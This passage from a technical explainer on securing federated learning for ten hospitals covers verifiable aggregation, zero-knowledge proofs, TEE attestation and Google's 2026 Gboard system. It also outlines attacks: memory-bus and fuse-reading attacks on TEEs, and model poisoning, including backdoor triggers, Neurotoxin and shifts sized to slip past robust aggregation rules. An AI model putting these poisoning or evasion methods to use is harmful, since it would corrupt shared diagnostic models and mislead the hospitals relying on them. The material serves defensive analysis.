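With bases 2 and 3, updates 5, 7 and 9, and random exponents 4, 1 and 6, the participants publish the commitments 2⁵·3⁴, 2⁷·3¹ and 2⁹·3⁶. Their product is 2²¹·3¹¹, so the coordinator has to report both the sum of the updates, 21, and the sum of the random exponents, 11. In wrap-around arithmetic, any possible update could have produced a given commitment with some random exponent, so the commitment alone reveals nothing about the update.

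The check is reliable only if nobody knows how the two bases are related. If the second base were 4, for example, the product would be 2²¹·4¹¹ = 2⁴³, which also equals 2²³·4¹⁰. The coordinator could then report 23 instead of 21 and pass the check.

The hospitals can combine this check with masks. Each publishes its commitment before sending its masked update, and adds its random exponent to the update as an extra masked entry. The coordinator learns only the totals, 21 and 11. One commitment can cover a whole update if each parameter has its own base. The hospitals can tell which commitments to multiply from the list of survivors they already sign in the masking protocol.

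Once the hospitals can check the sum, each can add the verified average to the model it already holds instead of accepting a finished model from the company. The company then cannot insert a backdoor just before release, as it does in the attack by Zhu and colleagues.

A cheaper check is possible with two servers that do not collude. Zhou (2026), in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, gives the participants a secret key with one number per parameter. Suppose the key is (3, 10) and the updates are (5, 1), (7, 2) and (9, 3). Each participant multiplies its update by the key, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a tag:

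| Participant | Update | Tag |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | (5, 1) | 3 × 5 + 10 × 1 = 25 |
| 2 | (7, 2) | 3 × 7 + 10 × 2 = 41 |
| 3 | (9, 3) | 3 × 9 + 10 × 3 = 57 |
| Sum | (21, 6) | 123 |

The participants split their tags between the two servers, just as they split their updates. When the total comes back, each participant checks that 3 × 21 + 10 × 6 also equals 123. To pass this check with a different total, a server would have to guess the key.

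For 20,000 parameters, a participant needs 18 milliseconds to prepare its message and 9.5 milliseconds to check the result. If the checking time grows in proportion to the model's size, checking 11 million parameters would take about five seconds. The tag stays the same size however large the model is. Every participant knows the key, so forgery becomes easy if one hospital passes it to a server. Zhou treats such collusion as out of scope.

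Zhou's scheme also protects the starting model, which a coordinator could otherwise poison before the first round. Each of the two servers sends a random seed, and the participants expand both seeds into the same random starting model. Neither server can influence the result as long as they do not collude.

New schemes of this kind deserve some caution. According to Zhou, researchers have broken the privacy or verification of VOSA, an earlier two-server design, and found problems in VerSA, which uses a single server.

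### Proving a more complicated calculation

A coordinator may also have to throw out suspicious updates before averaging the rest. The hospitals then need to know that it applied the agreed rule, but they should not see one another's updates. The coordinator can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

A small example shows how this is possible. Participant 1 has published 2⁵ and wants to prove that it knows the exponent.

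1. It picks a random number, say 13, and publishes 2¹³.
2. The checker replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The participant answers with 13 + 3 × 5 = 28.
4. The checker confirms that 2²⁸ equals 2¹³ × (2⁵)³.

The answer, 28, reveals nothing because the 13 was random and secret. A participant that could answer two different challenges for the same 2¹³ could calculate the exponent from the two answers, so a cheat who doesn't know the exponent can prepare for only one challenge and will almost certainly face a different one. The prover can avoid the back-and-forth by computing the challenge itself as a hash (an unpredictable fingerprint) of everything published so far.

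*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) builds on such proofs. Its aggregator compares each update's direction with that of the average, drops updates that differ too much, and averages the rest. It then proves that it did all three correctly. The proofs also hide how many updates it rejected, because an attacker who knew the number could learn to stay just inside the limit. Across the attacks tested, the method lost less than 4% accuracy on average.

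Participants publish their signed commitments on a board that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. The proof must cover every valid entry posted before the deadline, so the aggregator cannot leave out a hospital without being detected. This solves part of the exclusion problem. The company could still apply a biased rule, but the hospitals would have agreed to it in advance.

At the scales they tested, Lesaignoux and colleagues needed minutes to make and check the proofs, and hundreds of megabytes to store them. The proofs' size grows with the number of participants times the number of parameters. The prototype also publishes one commitment per parameter, which takes about 29 bytes on its 224-bit curve, compared with 2 bytes for the parameter itself. With an 11-million-parameter model, each of the ten hospitals would publish about 320 MB of commitments per round, not counting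 the proofs.

Lesaignoux and colleagues argue that collaborative medical imaging can tolerate minutes or even hours of extra computing, since collecting the scans takes far longer. But their aggregator still receives every update in plain form, because they decided that proving the rule while also hiding the inputs from the aggregator would be too much for one paper. This again exposes the hospitals to all the attacks that read private data from updates, so a plain sum with commitments and masks is the better choice for them unless they need the filtering.

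### Why noise is harder to check

Suppose the coordinator promises to add random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the total of 21, and then announces 25. The hospitals cannot tell whether it drew the noise of 4 at random or picked it. A commitment check does not help, because it rejects any total with noise added after the hospitals committed.

Even if the coordinator draws the noise honestly, it knows that the noise was 4, so it can subtract it and study the exact total. The hospitals can avoid both problems by adding noise to their own updates, but they then need extra noise in case some of them collude. Alternatively, they can use a machine that draws the noise without letting its operator see it.

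### Hardware that reports which code it runs

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor divides the machine among customers and can read everything in their memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes that access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, in which the processor encrypts each protected virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has and detects attempts to swap, replay or relocate that memory.

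AMD's attestation, the signed report that states what the machine loaded, works in four steps:

1. A small separate processor on the chip computes a hash of the software image as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
2. It puts the measurement, the firmware version and an identifier unique to the chip into a report. The software can add a short value of its own.
3. It signs the report with a key derived from a secret that AMD fixed in the chip during manufacturing.
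4. The person checking the report verifies the signature through a chain of certificates that ends with AMD, and compares the measurement with the expected one.

To use this, the ten hospitals could agree on the coordinator's source code, and each could compile it and note the measurement. At the start of a round, a hospital sends the coordinator a random number, and the coordinator's software puts that number and its own public encryption key into the report. If everything in the report matches, the hospital encrypts its update with that key. The random number shows that the report is new, and the key ensures that only the attested program can open the update.

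The report also covers the noise, since the code that draws it is part of the program. However, the hospitals must be able to build exactly the same file from the source code, which takes some care, and somebody has to read the code. In Asad and colleagues' terms, a measurement establishes identity, not behaviour, so a backdoored program also gets a valid report.

Phone users cannot read source code before each upload, so Google combines attestation with a transparency log, a public record of every program that may process the data. Outside experts can inspect this log on everyone's behalf.

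### Google's system of 2026

Daly and colleagues published a detailed description of the system in September 2026 and announced it on 2 October. The system builds on an architecture for phones described in *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024). Google now uses the system to train models for Gboard.

1. An engineer writes the training program in Python. An access policy contains the full program and the fingerprints of the software that may run it, and goes into the public log.
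2. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs. The phone checks that the log lists both the key service's software and the policy.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it to that policy and uploads it once.
4. When training begins, the key service gives decryption keys only to TEEs running the software that the policy lists.
5. A root TEE runs the program and passes parts of the work to worker TEEs. It checks each worker's attestation first and sends the data through an encrypted channel.
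6. The root TEE releases a result only if the key service records the release in the same step.

The policy can also limit the privacy loss. Daly and colleagues give an example in which the program stops with an error if the loss would exceed a maximum written into its code. Since the code is in the log, the engineers cannot raise the maximum without publishing a new policy, and data that phones have already uploaded stays tied to the old one.

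The key service runs on a cluster of servers that keep identical records using Raft, the majority-vote method described earlier. A single key server would be a new single point of failure, because losing its keys would make every upload useless.

The key service also uses its records to prevent an operator from running the same analysis repeatedly. If each run added fresh noise, the operator could average the results to remove most of it. Reusing the same noise is no safer, as Eichner and colleagues point out. The operator could run the analysis with and without one participant and subtract the results, which would cancel the noise and expose that participant's contribution.

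Eichner and colleagues also wanted protection against fake participants, which can defeat plain secure aggregation. The TEE caps each phone's influence and adds enough noise to hide any one phone's contribution, so the privacy guarantee holds even if every other phone is fake.

### Recovering from a crash in round 206

A crash complicates the rule against repeated releases, because the replacement has to redo some work. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program trains for 1,000 rounds, saving encrypted recovery data after every round and releasing a noisy model after every tenth. The root TEE fails during round 206.

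A new root TEE may restart from the data saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from round 199, because it would then release the model from round 200 a second time with different noise. Anyone who averaged the two versions would cut the noise by a factor of 1.4, and the privacy accounting would not reflect this.

Only a TEE running the same program can use the saved state, because the key service controls the key that decrypts it. The operator stores the state but cannot read it or substitute an older copy, because the key service records which recovery data go with the latest release.

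The ten hospitals could fill the same role for their own coordinator. The program inside the TEE would release the result of round 41 only after eight hospitals had signed a statement that they had not yet seen a result for that round. An operator who restored an old copy of the machine could not get those signatures. The hospitals would have to store the round number reliably, but it takes up only a few bytes.

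### What Google gained

The privacy figures use zCDP, short for zero-concentrated differential privacy. It expresses the privacy cost as a single number, $\rho$, and smaller is better. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, when one person can move the result by at most $\Delta$, the cost is

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Halving the noise therefore quadruples the privacy loss $\rho$. Losses from separate releases add up, which makes $\rho$ convenient for training over thousands of rounds. A standard formula converts it to the earlier measure: $\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$.

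| | Old system | TEE system |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Japanese model** | | |
| Phones that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| **English model, comparison at 5,000 rounds** | | |
| Most rounds that used one phone's data | 8 | 3 |
| Shortest gap between those rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
| Relative noise needed for a zCDP of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| **English model, test with Gboard users** | | |
| zCDP | 0.641 | 0.215 |
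| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

With $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the last two zCDP values correspond to $\varepsilon$ of about 8.3 and 4.7. One person's data could make a given result at most about 4,100 times as likely under the old model and about 106 times as likely under the new one. The new guarantee is much stronger but still loose in the worst case.

Most of the improvement comes from better scheduling. Under the old system, a phone had to train when the server selected it. Now it uploads once, and the program can use the uploads in any order. Training for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each takes 32.5 million contributions. If these are spread evenly over the 11.8 million uploads, each phone contributes at most three times, about 1,800 rounds apart. Training needs less noise when each phone contributes fewer times and at wider intervals.

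In the live test, which had 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast as before and corrected the keyboard's suggestions about as often. The comparison is imperfect because Google recalculated the old model's privacy loss as if that model had used the newer noise method. Daly and colleagues also tested only one configuration per model, so better settings may exist for the new system.

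The largest model trained this way has 10 million parameters, about as many as the hospitals' image network. Training needed as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues expect much larger models to need graphics processors inside the worker TEEs and faster links between the root and the workers.

### Raw data in the data centre

People can reasonably disagree about whether phones should upload encrypted training data instead of updates.

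Supporters can say that the old arrangement protected people less than it seemed to, because updates can leak private text too and nobody outside Google could check what its servers did with them. Now outsiders can read the server's program before any data arrives, and they can check the released model's privacy guarantee. Phones also do far less work, so the model can also learn from people whose phones are rarely idle.

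Critics can raise Avent and colleagues' objection here too, that a breach would expose more, in this case what millions of people typed. The uploads also stay in storage for days or weeks. The key service is meant to permanently end access to them after a set period, 30 days in one example, but Daly and colleagues describe this enforcement as best-effort.

The operator can load settings and private per-user processing code while the published program runs, and the log does not record them. Auditors cannot see these inputs, but they can confirm from the program that the inputs cannot weaken the differential privacy guarantee. The operator can also see which uploads each round uses, though not their contents.

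The strongest of these objections depends on whether the hardware can prevent its secrets from leaking. If it can, the new system protects people better, because outsiders can check a promise they previously had to take on trust.

### Attacks on the hardware

Current AMD and Intel servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker who can watch the connection between processor and memory can therefore build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them when they reappear.

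*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel server, using a home-made device placed between the server and its DDR5 memory, the current standard. The device cost less than $1,000, while an earlier attack of this type had cost about $170,000. Signing with the key loads values from a table in memory. The researchers recorded the encrypted table, watched which entries the processor loaded and worked out the key. With it they could sign false attestation reports for programs running outside any TEE.

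The same method did not produce forged AMD reports, because AMD keeps its attestation key out of ordinary memory, but it extracted a private key from software running inside an AMD TEE, even with the chip's newest protection turned on. Chuang and colleagues also passed off another computer's attestation for an NVIDIA graphics processor as their own, which matters for any plan to train larger models on such hardware.

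Battering RAM is an even cheaper attack. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham put a circuit board costing less than 50 euros between the processor and the memory. The board redirects memory addresses so that the attacker can reach protected data. AMD added a start-up check after a related attack in 2024, but the board passes it by behaving normally at first and redirecting addresses later. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff in a data centre could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

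Both attacks need someone to open the server, but the one in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) needs only software. It targets EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Each chip contains a secret root seed, which AMD hashes repeatedly to make a different signing key for each firmware version. Newer versions get a value that has been hashed fewer times. Since nobody can reverse a hash, an attacker who breaks old firmware cannot compute the key for new firmware. But anyone with the root seed can compute every version's key.

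Shen and Qin first used a known flaw in the chip's start-up code to run their own software on the security processor. The seed sits in 256 fuses, which the software could write to but not read. A fuse can change only from 0 to 1, so they set one fuse, restarted the machine, and checked the signing key, which changed only if the bit had been 0. Repeating this for every fuse gave them the whole seed, which let them forge reports for any firmware version.

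AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. Disclosure does not protect anyone who relies on attestation from these chips, because the start-up code is permanent and an attacker who controls a Milan server can still load the old firmware. Requiring a recent firmware version does not help, because the forged report will show one. The hospitals should refuse all attestations from Milan processors.

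AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for the physical attacks, since SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of criminals using TEE.fail, and that software workarounds would probably be expensive. Chuang and colleagues expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel has said it cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors through an update.

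### Guarded machines and a second layer

One defence against attacks that require physical access is to keep the machine locked up, but an attestation report doesn't show where the machine is. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) suggests that cloud providers publish the identifiers of the chips in their data centres, so that users can check whether the chip in a report is listed.

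A later design, *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), links the report to a second security chip in the server, which the cloud provider certifies. The provider must therefore be trusted. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering with its own machines.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, offers a simpler method that any organisation can use. The organisation signs a certificate for each chip in its care, and users compare the chip identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation report. A report from an attacker's machine fails this test even if the attacker has stolen a signing key, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to one particular chip. The check adds about five milliseconds. The main alternatives compare as follows:

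| Method | Who endorses the machine | Chips covered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK keys | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD | Seemingly closed to other organisations |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel | One vendor |
| Rezabek and colleagues' second chip | The cloud provider | Intel in the prototype | Reading the second chip takes 0.3 to 0.55 seconds |
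| Proof of Cloud Alliance registry | A majority of its members | Any with a chip identifier | Costly steps such as inspecting machines in person |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | Tested on Arm only in emulation |

An endorsement is only as reliable as the endorser's physical security. In the hospitals' arrangement, the company operates the coordinator but the cloud provider houses it, so a physical attack would need help from the provider's staff. Google designs, operates and houses its own system. Its TEEs can protect users from intruders and from individual employees who control the software, but offer little protection if Google itself decides to physically tamper with its servers.

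Cryptography can provide a second layer of protection. Eichner and colleagues describe combining TEEs with secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate together without seeing one another's data, as an important future direction. Google already does something similar for its SafetyCore statistics by running a single-message protocol inside TEEs. It does not yet do this for the system that trains on uploaded data, and hiding raw data this way would need far more computing resources than hiding a sum.

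The hospitals have an easier task, because they only need to combine updates. If they send masked updates to a coordinator inside a TEE, an attacker who defeats the hardware gets only the sum. To recover a single update, the attacker would also have to break the masks, which takes at least six colluding hospitals. The hospitals could let the TEE add the noise and accept that a hardware failure exposes the exact sum, or add their own noise and lose some accuracy.

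### What a valid attestation leaves unproved

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip signed a report about certain software, provided nobody has stolen the chip's key. It does not show that the software is correct. If the program draws its noise from a faulty random number generator, the report will still be valid even though the privacy guarantee is false. Attestation also does not verify the inputs, so a hospital with mislabelled scans can spoil the model even if the machine is secure.

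AMD's report covers the software as it was at launch, so the measurement does not change if an attacker exploits a bug an hour later. Rezabek and colleagues note that Intel's processors can also record some software that loads after launch, but this doesn't reveal every intrusion either.

With a TEE, the hospitals trust fewer parties, but they have to trust the chip maker much more. For AMD, according to Asad and colleagues, this includes trusting its manufacturing, its handling of the root keys, its firmware and the service that distributes its certificates. The hospitals could run two servers with chips from different makers and split each update between them. But the TEE.fail attack worked on both Intel and AMD, so the servers should also be in different buildings with different staff.

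Users of Google's system also rely on the transparency log. Its operator could show one version to phones and another to auditors unless independent parties compare copies. The log is useful only if someone competent reads it, and a harmful program could process data from the day its policy appears until an expert notices. Ten hospitals can write a contract that names a person who must review and sign each new version of the program before the coordinator may use it.

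The host controls the power switch, so a TEE doesn't protect against an outage, and the hospitals still need the failover arrangements. The host can also watch how long operations take and how the program uses shared parts of the processor, which sometimes reveals secrets. And it has the physical access that the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks require. The hospitals should choose a host with no interest in their data, and the contract should state who may open the server and who must be present.

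## Limiting the damage from dishonest participants

Even a coordinator that runs exactly the agreed program combines whatever updates the participants send, so one hospital's harmful update affects the model all ten hospitals share. Sending a harmful update on purpose is called poisoning. The coordinator cannot tell sabotage from a mistake, such as an export script that mixed up a hospital's labels, so the same defences have to cover both.

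### What a bad participant can send

| Method | What the participant does | Effect on the diagnostic model |
|---|---|---|
| Garbage | Sends random numbers, or its real update with the sign reversed | Accuracy collapses or training stalls, usually within a few rounds |
| Mislabelled data | Trains normally on scans with the wrong diagnoses | Errors on particular diagnoses |
| Backdoor | Adds a small mark to some scans and labels them healthy | Normal results, except on scans with the mark |
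| Nudging | Shifts its update slightly in the same harmful direction every round | Lower accuracy than the hospitals could have had, with no suspicious round |

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers only with a hospital's scans. This gives them limited power, because the normal training program still computes the update. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the hospital's federated learning software and can send any numbers as the update.

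*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks 15 attacks and 17 defences and lists what the attacker must know for each attack. Sending random noise or reversing the signs of an update requires no knowledge of other participants, and simple statistical rules mostly stop both attacks. Later attacks imitate honest updates, so they are harder to filter out.

Backdoor attackers often multiply their update to offset the averaging. Late in training, when honest updates are close to zero, one of ten hospitals can raise a parameter by about 2 by sending 20. Zhang and colleagues' survey also describes subtler methods. Several attackers can each train on one fragment of a trigger, so that only the complete trigger activates the backdoor. Neurotoxin changes only the parameters that honest participants rarely change, so later rounds do not overwrite the backdoor. According to Kairouz and colleagues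 in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, targeted attacks may need fewer attackers than attempts to ruin the whole model.

### Replacing the average

If five hospitals send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −50 for one parameter, the mean is −46/5 = −9.2, so a single bad update reverses the direction of training for that parameter. An attacker who knows the other four updates can produce any mean it likes. For example, sending 21 makes the mean 5.

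Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the effect of a few bad updates. The two simplest rules treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value, which is 1.0 here. The trimmed mean removes the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which gives (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0)/3 = 0.97. The trimmed mean has to remove at least as many values at each end as there are bad participants.

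Krum looks at whole updates instead. It assumes that honest updates lie close together and picks the one with the nearest neighbours. With $n$ participants, of whom at most $m$ are bad, each update $u_i$ gets the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - m - 2$ updates closest to $u_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the result, and the coordinator discards all the others. In the example, with one bad participant, each score covers two neighbours. The updates of 1.0 score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and −50 scores about 5,200.

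Norm clipping keeps every participant's update but limits its length. The coordinator scales any update longer than a threshold $\tau$ down to length $\tau$. With a threshold of 2, the −50 update becomes −2 and the mean is 0.4. Centred clipping works better because it limits each update's distance from a guess, such as the previous round's result. If the guess is 1.0 and the threshold is 0.5, the −50 update becomes 0.5 and the mean is 0.9.

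The coordinator can also score updates against a small trusted dataset. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, describe how a well-known method of this kind, FLTrust, works:

1. The server trains on about 100 trusted examples to get an update of its own.
2. It gives each participant a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the participant's update and the server's. The score is 1 if they point the same way, and negative scores become 0.
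3. It rescales every update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

If the server's update is (1, 0), a participant that sends (3, 4) gets a score of 0.6, and the server scales its update down to (0.6, 0.8). A participant that sends (−50, 0) gets a score of zero.

| Rule | Result for the five updates | Share of bad participants it should tolerate |
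|---|---:|---|
| Mean | −9.2 | None |
| Median | 1.0 | Just under half |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | Just under half |
| Krum | 1.0 | Just under half by its original claim; under a quarter in a later proof that allows differing data |
| Norm clipping, threshold 2 | 0.4 | No proven share, but each participant's pull has a limit |
| Centred clipping, threshold 0.5 | 0.9 | One tenth |
| Trusted dataset | 1.0 | No fixed share; everything depends on the trusted data |

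The shares come from mathematical guarantees, and Kairouz and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind such guarantees often fail in federated learning. The rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared them with plain averaging on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using 1,000 participants whose data differed. Norm clipping and the trimmed mean matched plain averaging's 86.6% accuracy, but the median reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%, since it learns from one participant per round.

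The coordinator needs to see individual updates to apply any of these rules except clipping, which each hospital could do before sending its update. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the coordinator.

### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

Robust rules look for updates that stand out, so an attacker can try not to. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, calculated how far an attacker can move without being noticed. For ten hospitals, two of them dishonest, the calculation goes like this:

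1. A majority is six, so the two attackers need four honest hospitals on their side of the honest mean, further out than themselves.
2. If honest updates follow a bell curve, four hospitals in ten lie more than 0.25 standard deviations below the mean.
3. Both attackers therefore send the honest mean minus 0.25 standard deviations, for every parameter.

With four attackers, the distance grows to 0.84 standard deviations. These shifts are small, but the honest mean is also small late in training. Suppose eight honest hospitals send −0.14, −0.08, −0.03, 0.00, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.16. Their mean and median are both 0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.09. Two attackers each send about −0.01, well inside the honest range. The median of all ten values is now halfway between −0.01 and 0.00, or −0.005, so training moves in the wrong direction.

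In their tests, 20% corrupt participants cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50%. That share could instead plant a backdoor without hurting accuracy. The attackers did not know which rule the server used, but the same false updates got past the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, a stricter rule that combines the other two and tolerates only one bad hospital in ten. They did not need to see honest updates either. All participants had similar data, so the attackers could estimate the mean and spread of those updates from their own.

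Attackers can also search for the largest shift that an aggregation rule will accept. In the attacks Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, attackers estimate the average honest update, choose a harmful direction, and move along it as far as possible. If they know the rule, they test each candidate against it. If they don't, they stay within the distances between honest updates. When the attackers had no access to honest updates, a CIFAR-10 model lost 45.6% of its accuracy if they knew the rule and 44.5% if they didn't. Keeping the rule secret would therefore have protected the participants very little.

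Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence called divide-and-conquer, which finds the direction in which updates vary most and removes the updates that lie furthest along it. The most damaging attack against it was their own, made with full knowledge of how the defence works. Even so, the worst loss on that CIFAR-10 model fell from 36.8% to 6.1%. The defence's guarantee assumes that honest participants have similar data. When their data differed, the defence clearly beat older rules only if the attacker could not see honest updates.

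### Honest hospitals that look like attackers

Suppose nine of the ten hospitals send an update of 1.0, and the tenth, a specialist centre for a rare disease, sends 3.0. The mean is 1.2. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give 1.0, so the centre has no influence on the model. If this happens every round, the effect is the same as if the company had secretly excluded the centre.

No rule can fully solve this problem, because the coordinator receives the same ten numbers in two different situations:

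- If the specialist is honest, the right answer is the mean of all ten, 1.2.
- If the tenth hospital is an attacker, the right answer is the mean of the other nine, 1.0.

The coordinator has to give one answer for both. Whatever it chooses, it will be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a general version of this argument. If a share $\delta$ of participants is bad and $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest participants' gradients differ, then for some problems every method ends with a squared gradient of at least

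$$\text{constant} \times \delta\,\zeta^2$$

The gradient would be zero at the best model. More rounds of training do not lower the floor on its size, because they do not reveal which participants are honest. The floor disappears if all participants have the same data or none are dishonest.

An aggregation rule can fail even without an attacker when participants hold different data. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit-recognition model on data in which some digits were much rarer than others, and gave participants different digits. Aggregating with the median reached 80% accuracy, which corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. In a second test, five of 25 participants were malicious and copied one honest participant's update every round. A filter cannot detect the copies, because they are identical to an honest update, but they make that update count six times.

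| Rule | Rare digits, no attackers | With bucketing | Copying attack | With bucketing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing reduces the variance between the inputs to a robust aggregation rule. The coordinator puts participants into random groups, averages the updates within each group, and applies the rule to the averages. Groups of two halve the variance but can double the share of bad inputs. For example, if one of ten hospitals is dishonest, it spoils one of five groups. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that the variance falls only on average, so attackers can wait for rounds in which the grouping leaves it high.

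Bucketing does not help the specialist much in the example, because its group averages 2.0, the other four groups average 1.0, and the median is still 1.0. Centred clipping does better. With a guess of 1.0 and a threshold of 1, the specialist's 3.0 counts as 2.0, so the result is 1.1, halfway between the two possible right answers. If the tenth hospital is an attacker that sends −50, the result is 0.9, again an error of 0.1. The hospitals must choose the threshold themselves, and Karimireddy and colleagues describe setting it automatically as an open question, but they still strongly recommend centred clipping for practical use.

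They also describe a way around the floor. If a model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data, the honest gradients shrink to zero as training finishes, so a bad update stands out. This holds only if the data are consistent. If two hospitals labeled the same finding differently, their gradients would keep disagreeing, however large the model.

In a federation of ten hospitals, unlike a network of phones, when one member's updates are unusual, radiologists from the others can review how it selects and labels its scans, which provides information the coordinator lacks.

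### Separate trust scores for each group

The specialist also does badly under FLTrust if the trusted scans come from general hospitals, because its update points in a different direction from the server's. Rassou and Gonzalez therefore divide participants into groups with similar data. Each group has its own trusted dataset and calculates its own trust scores, and a second step combines the groups' results.

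They tested FoggyTrust with 100 participants in ten groups, 20% of them malicious. Two of the attacks came from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), which designed them to defeat Krum and the trimmed mean. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Designed against Krum | 32.1% | 48.4% |
| Designed against the trimmed mean | 32.6% | 51.7% |
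| Mislabelled data | 52.8% | 50.0% |

None of these attackers adapted their attacks to FoggyTrust. Mislabelling got past it more easily because the updates still look plausible, and a group of ten has less room for error than a federation of 100. The groups also matched the data unusually well because Rassou and Gonzalez sorted participants by their most common image type.

In a test on wildlife photographs with 30 participants in three regions, plain averaging beat both trust methods, even under attack. The test ran for only 200 rounds, and light, weather and camera angle varied widely within each region.

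Each group also needs enough trusted data. On a digit-recognition task, accuracy fell from 96% to 79% when the groups had ten trusted examples each instead of 100. The ten hospitals would need separate trusted scans for the specialist, which might be the only member of its group. Someone would have to collect these scans with patients' consent, and whoever labels them could bias the model.

### How likely poisoning is

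Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued in 2021 that research on poisoning attacks exaggerates the danger. Many papers assume that attackers control 20 to 50% of participants. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar's team considered 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, since model poisoning requires breaking into each device.

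Buying enough $25 phones to make up 0.01% of a billion devices would cost $2.5 million before any engineering work. Criminals with that many hacked phones could make more money by stealing passwords, and an insider who could reach 10% of users could probably control the server anyway.

They then measured the damage under plain averaging at these shares:

| Task | Accuracy, no attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% poison their updates |
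|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Losing 10 percentage points of accuracy is serious when the attacker controls only one device in 10,000, so plain averaging is not always safe. But with simple defences such as norm clipping, even 1% malicious participants reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Limiting how much data each participant may contribute was also highly effective against data poisoning.

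Even so, the same paper acknowledges that small losses can matter. If an attack holds a model at 80% accuracy when 85% was possible, its owner has nothing to compare it with and may never find out.

For federations of organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective, even against plain averaging. They considered model poisoning unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. That argument is less convincing for the ten hospitals. One compromised hospital is 10% of the federation, a thousand times the compromised share assumed for phones. A contract may deter a hospital's management but not an intruder, and the FLARE flaws of 2026 show how an intruder might get in.

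Later research supports parts of both views. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *PoisonedFL*, made attacks more practical by having malicious participants push the model in a consistent direction over many rounds, which requires no knowledge of honest updates or data. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that a server that switches between existing defences can withstand a large share of poisoned updates. But it also introduces an attack, Trapsetter, that lowers accuracy by 8 to 10% more than earlier ones, and concludes that existing defences "should not be regarded as secure".

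Rassou and Gonzalez's data-poisoning results agree with the 2021 argument. When 20% of participants mislabelled their data in a clothing-recognition task, plain averaging scored 89.4%, higher than every robust rule they compared it with. The results for language models are different.

### Fine-tuning language models

Organisations that fine-tune a language model together usually use LoRA, so they seldom send updates for the whole model. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to a layer's weights. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 (16.8 million) weights, rank-8 matrices contain 65,536 numbers in total.

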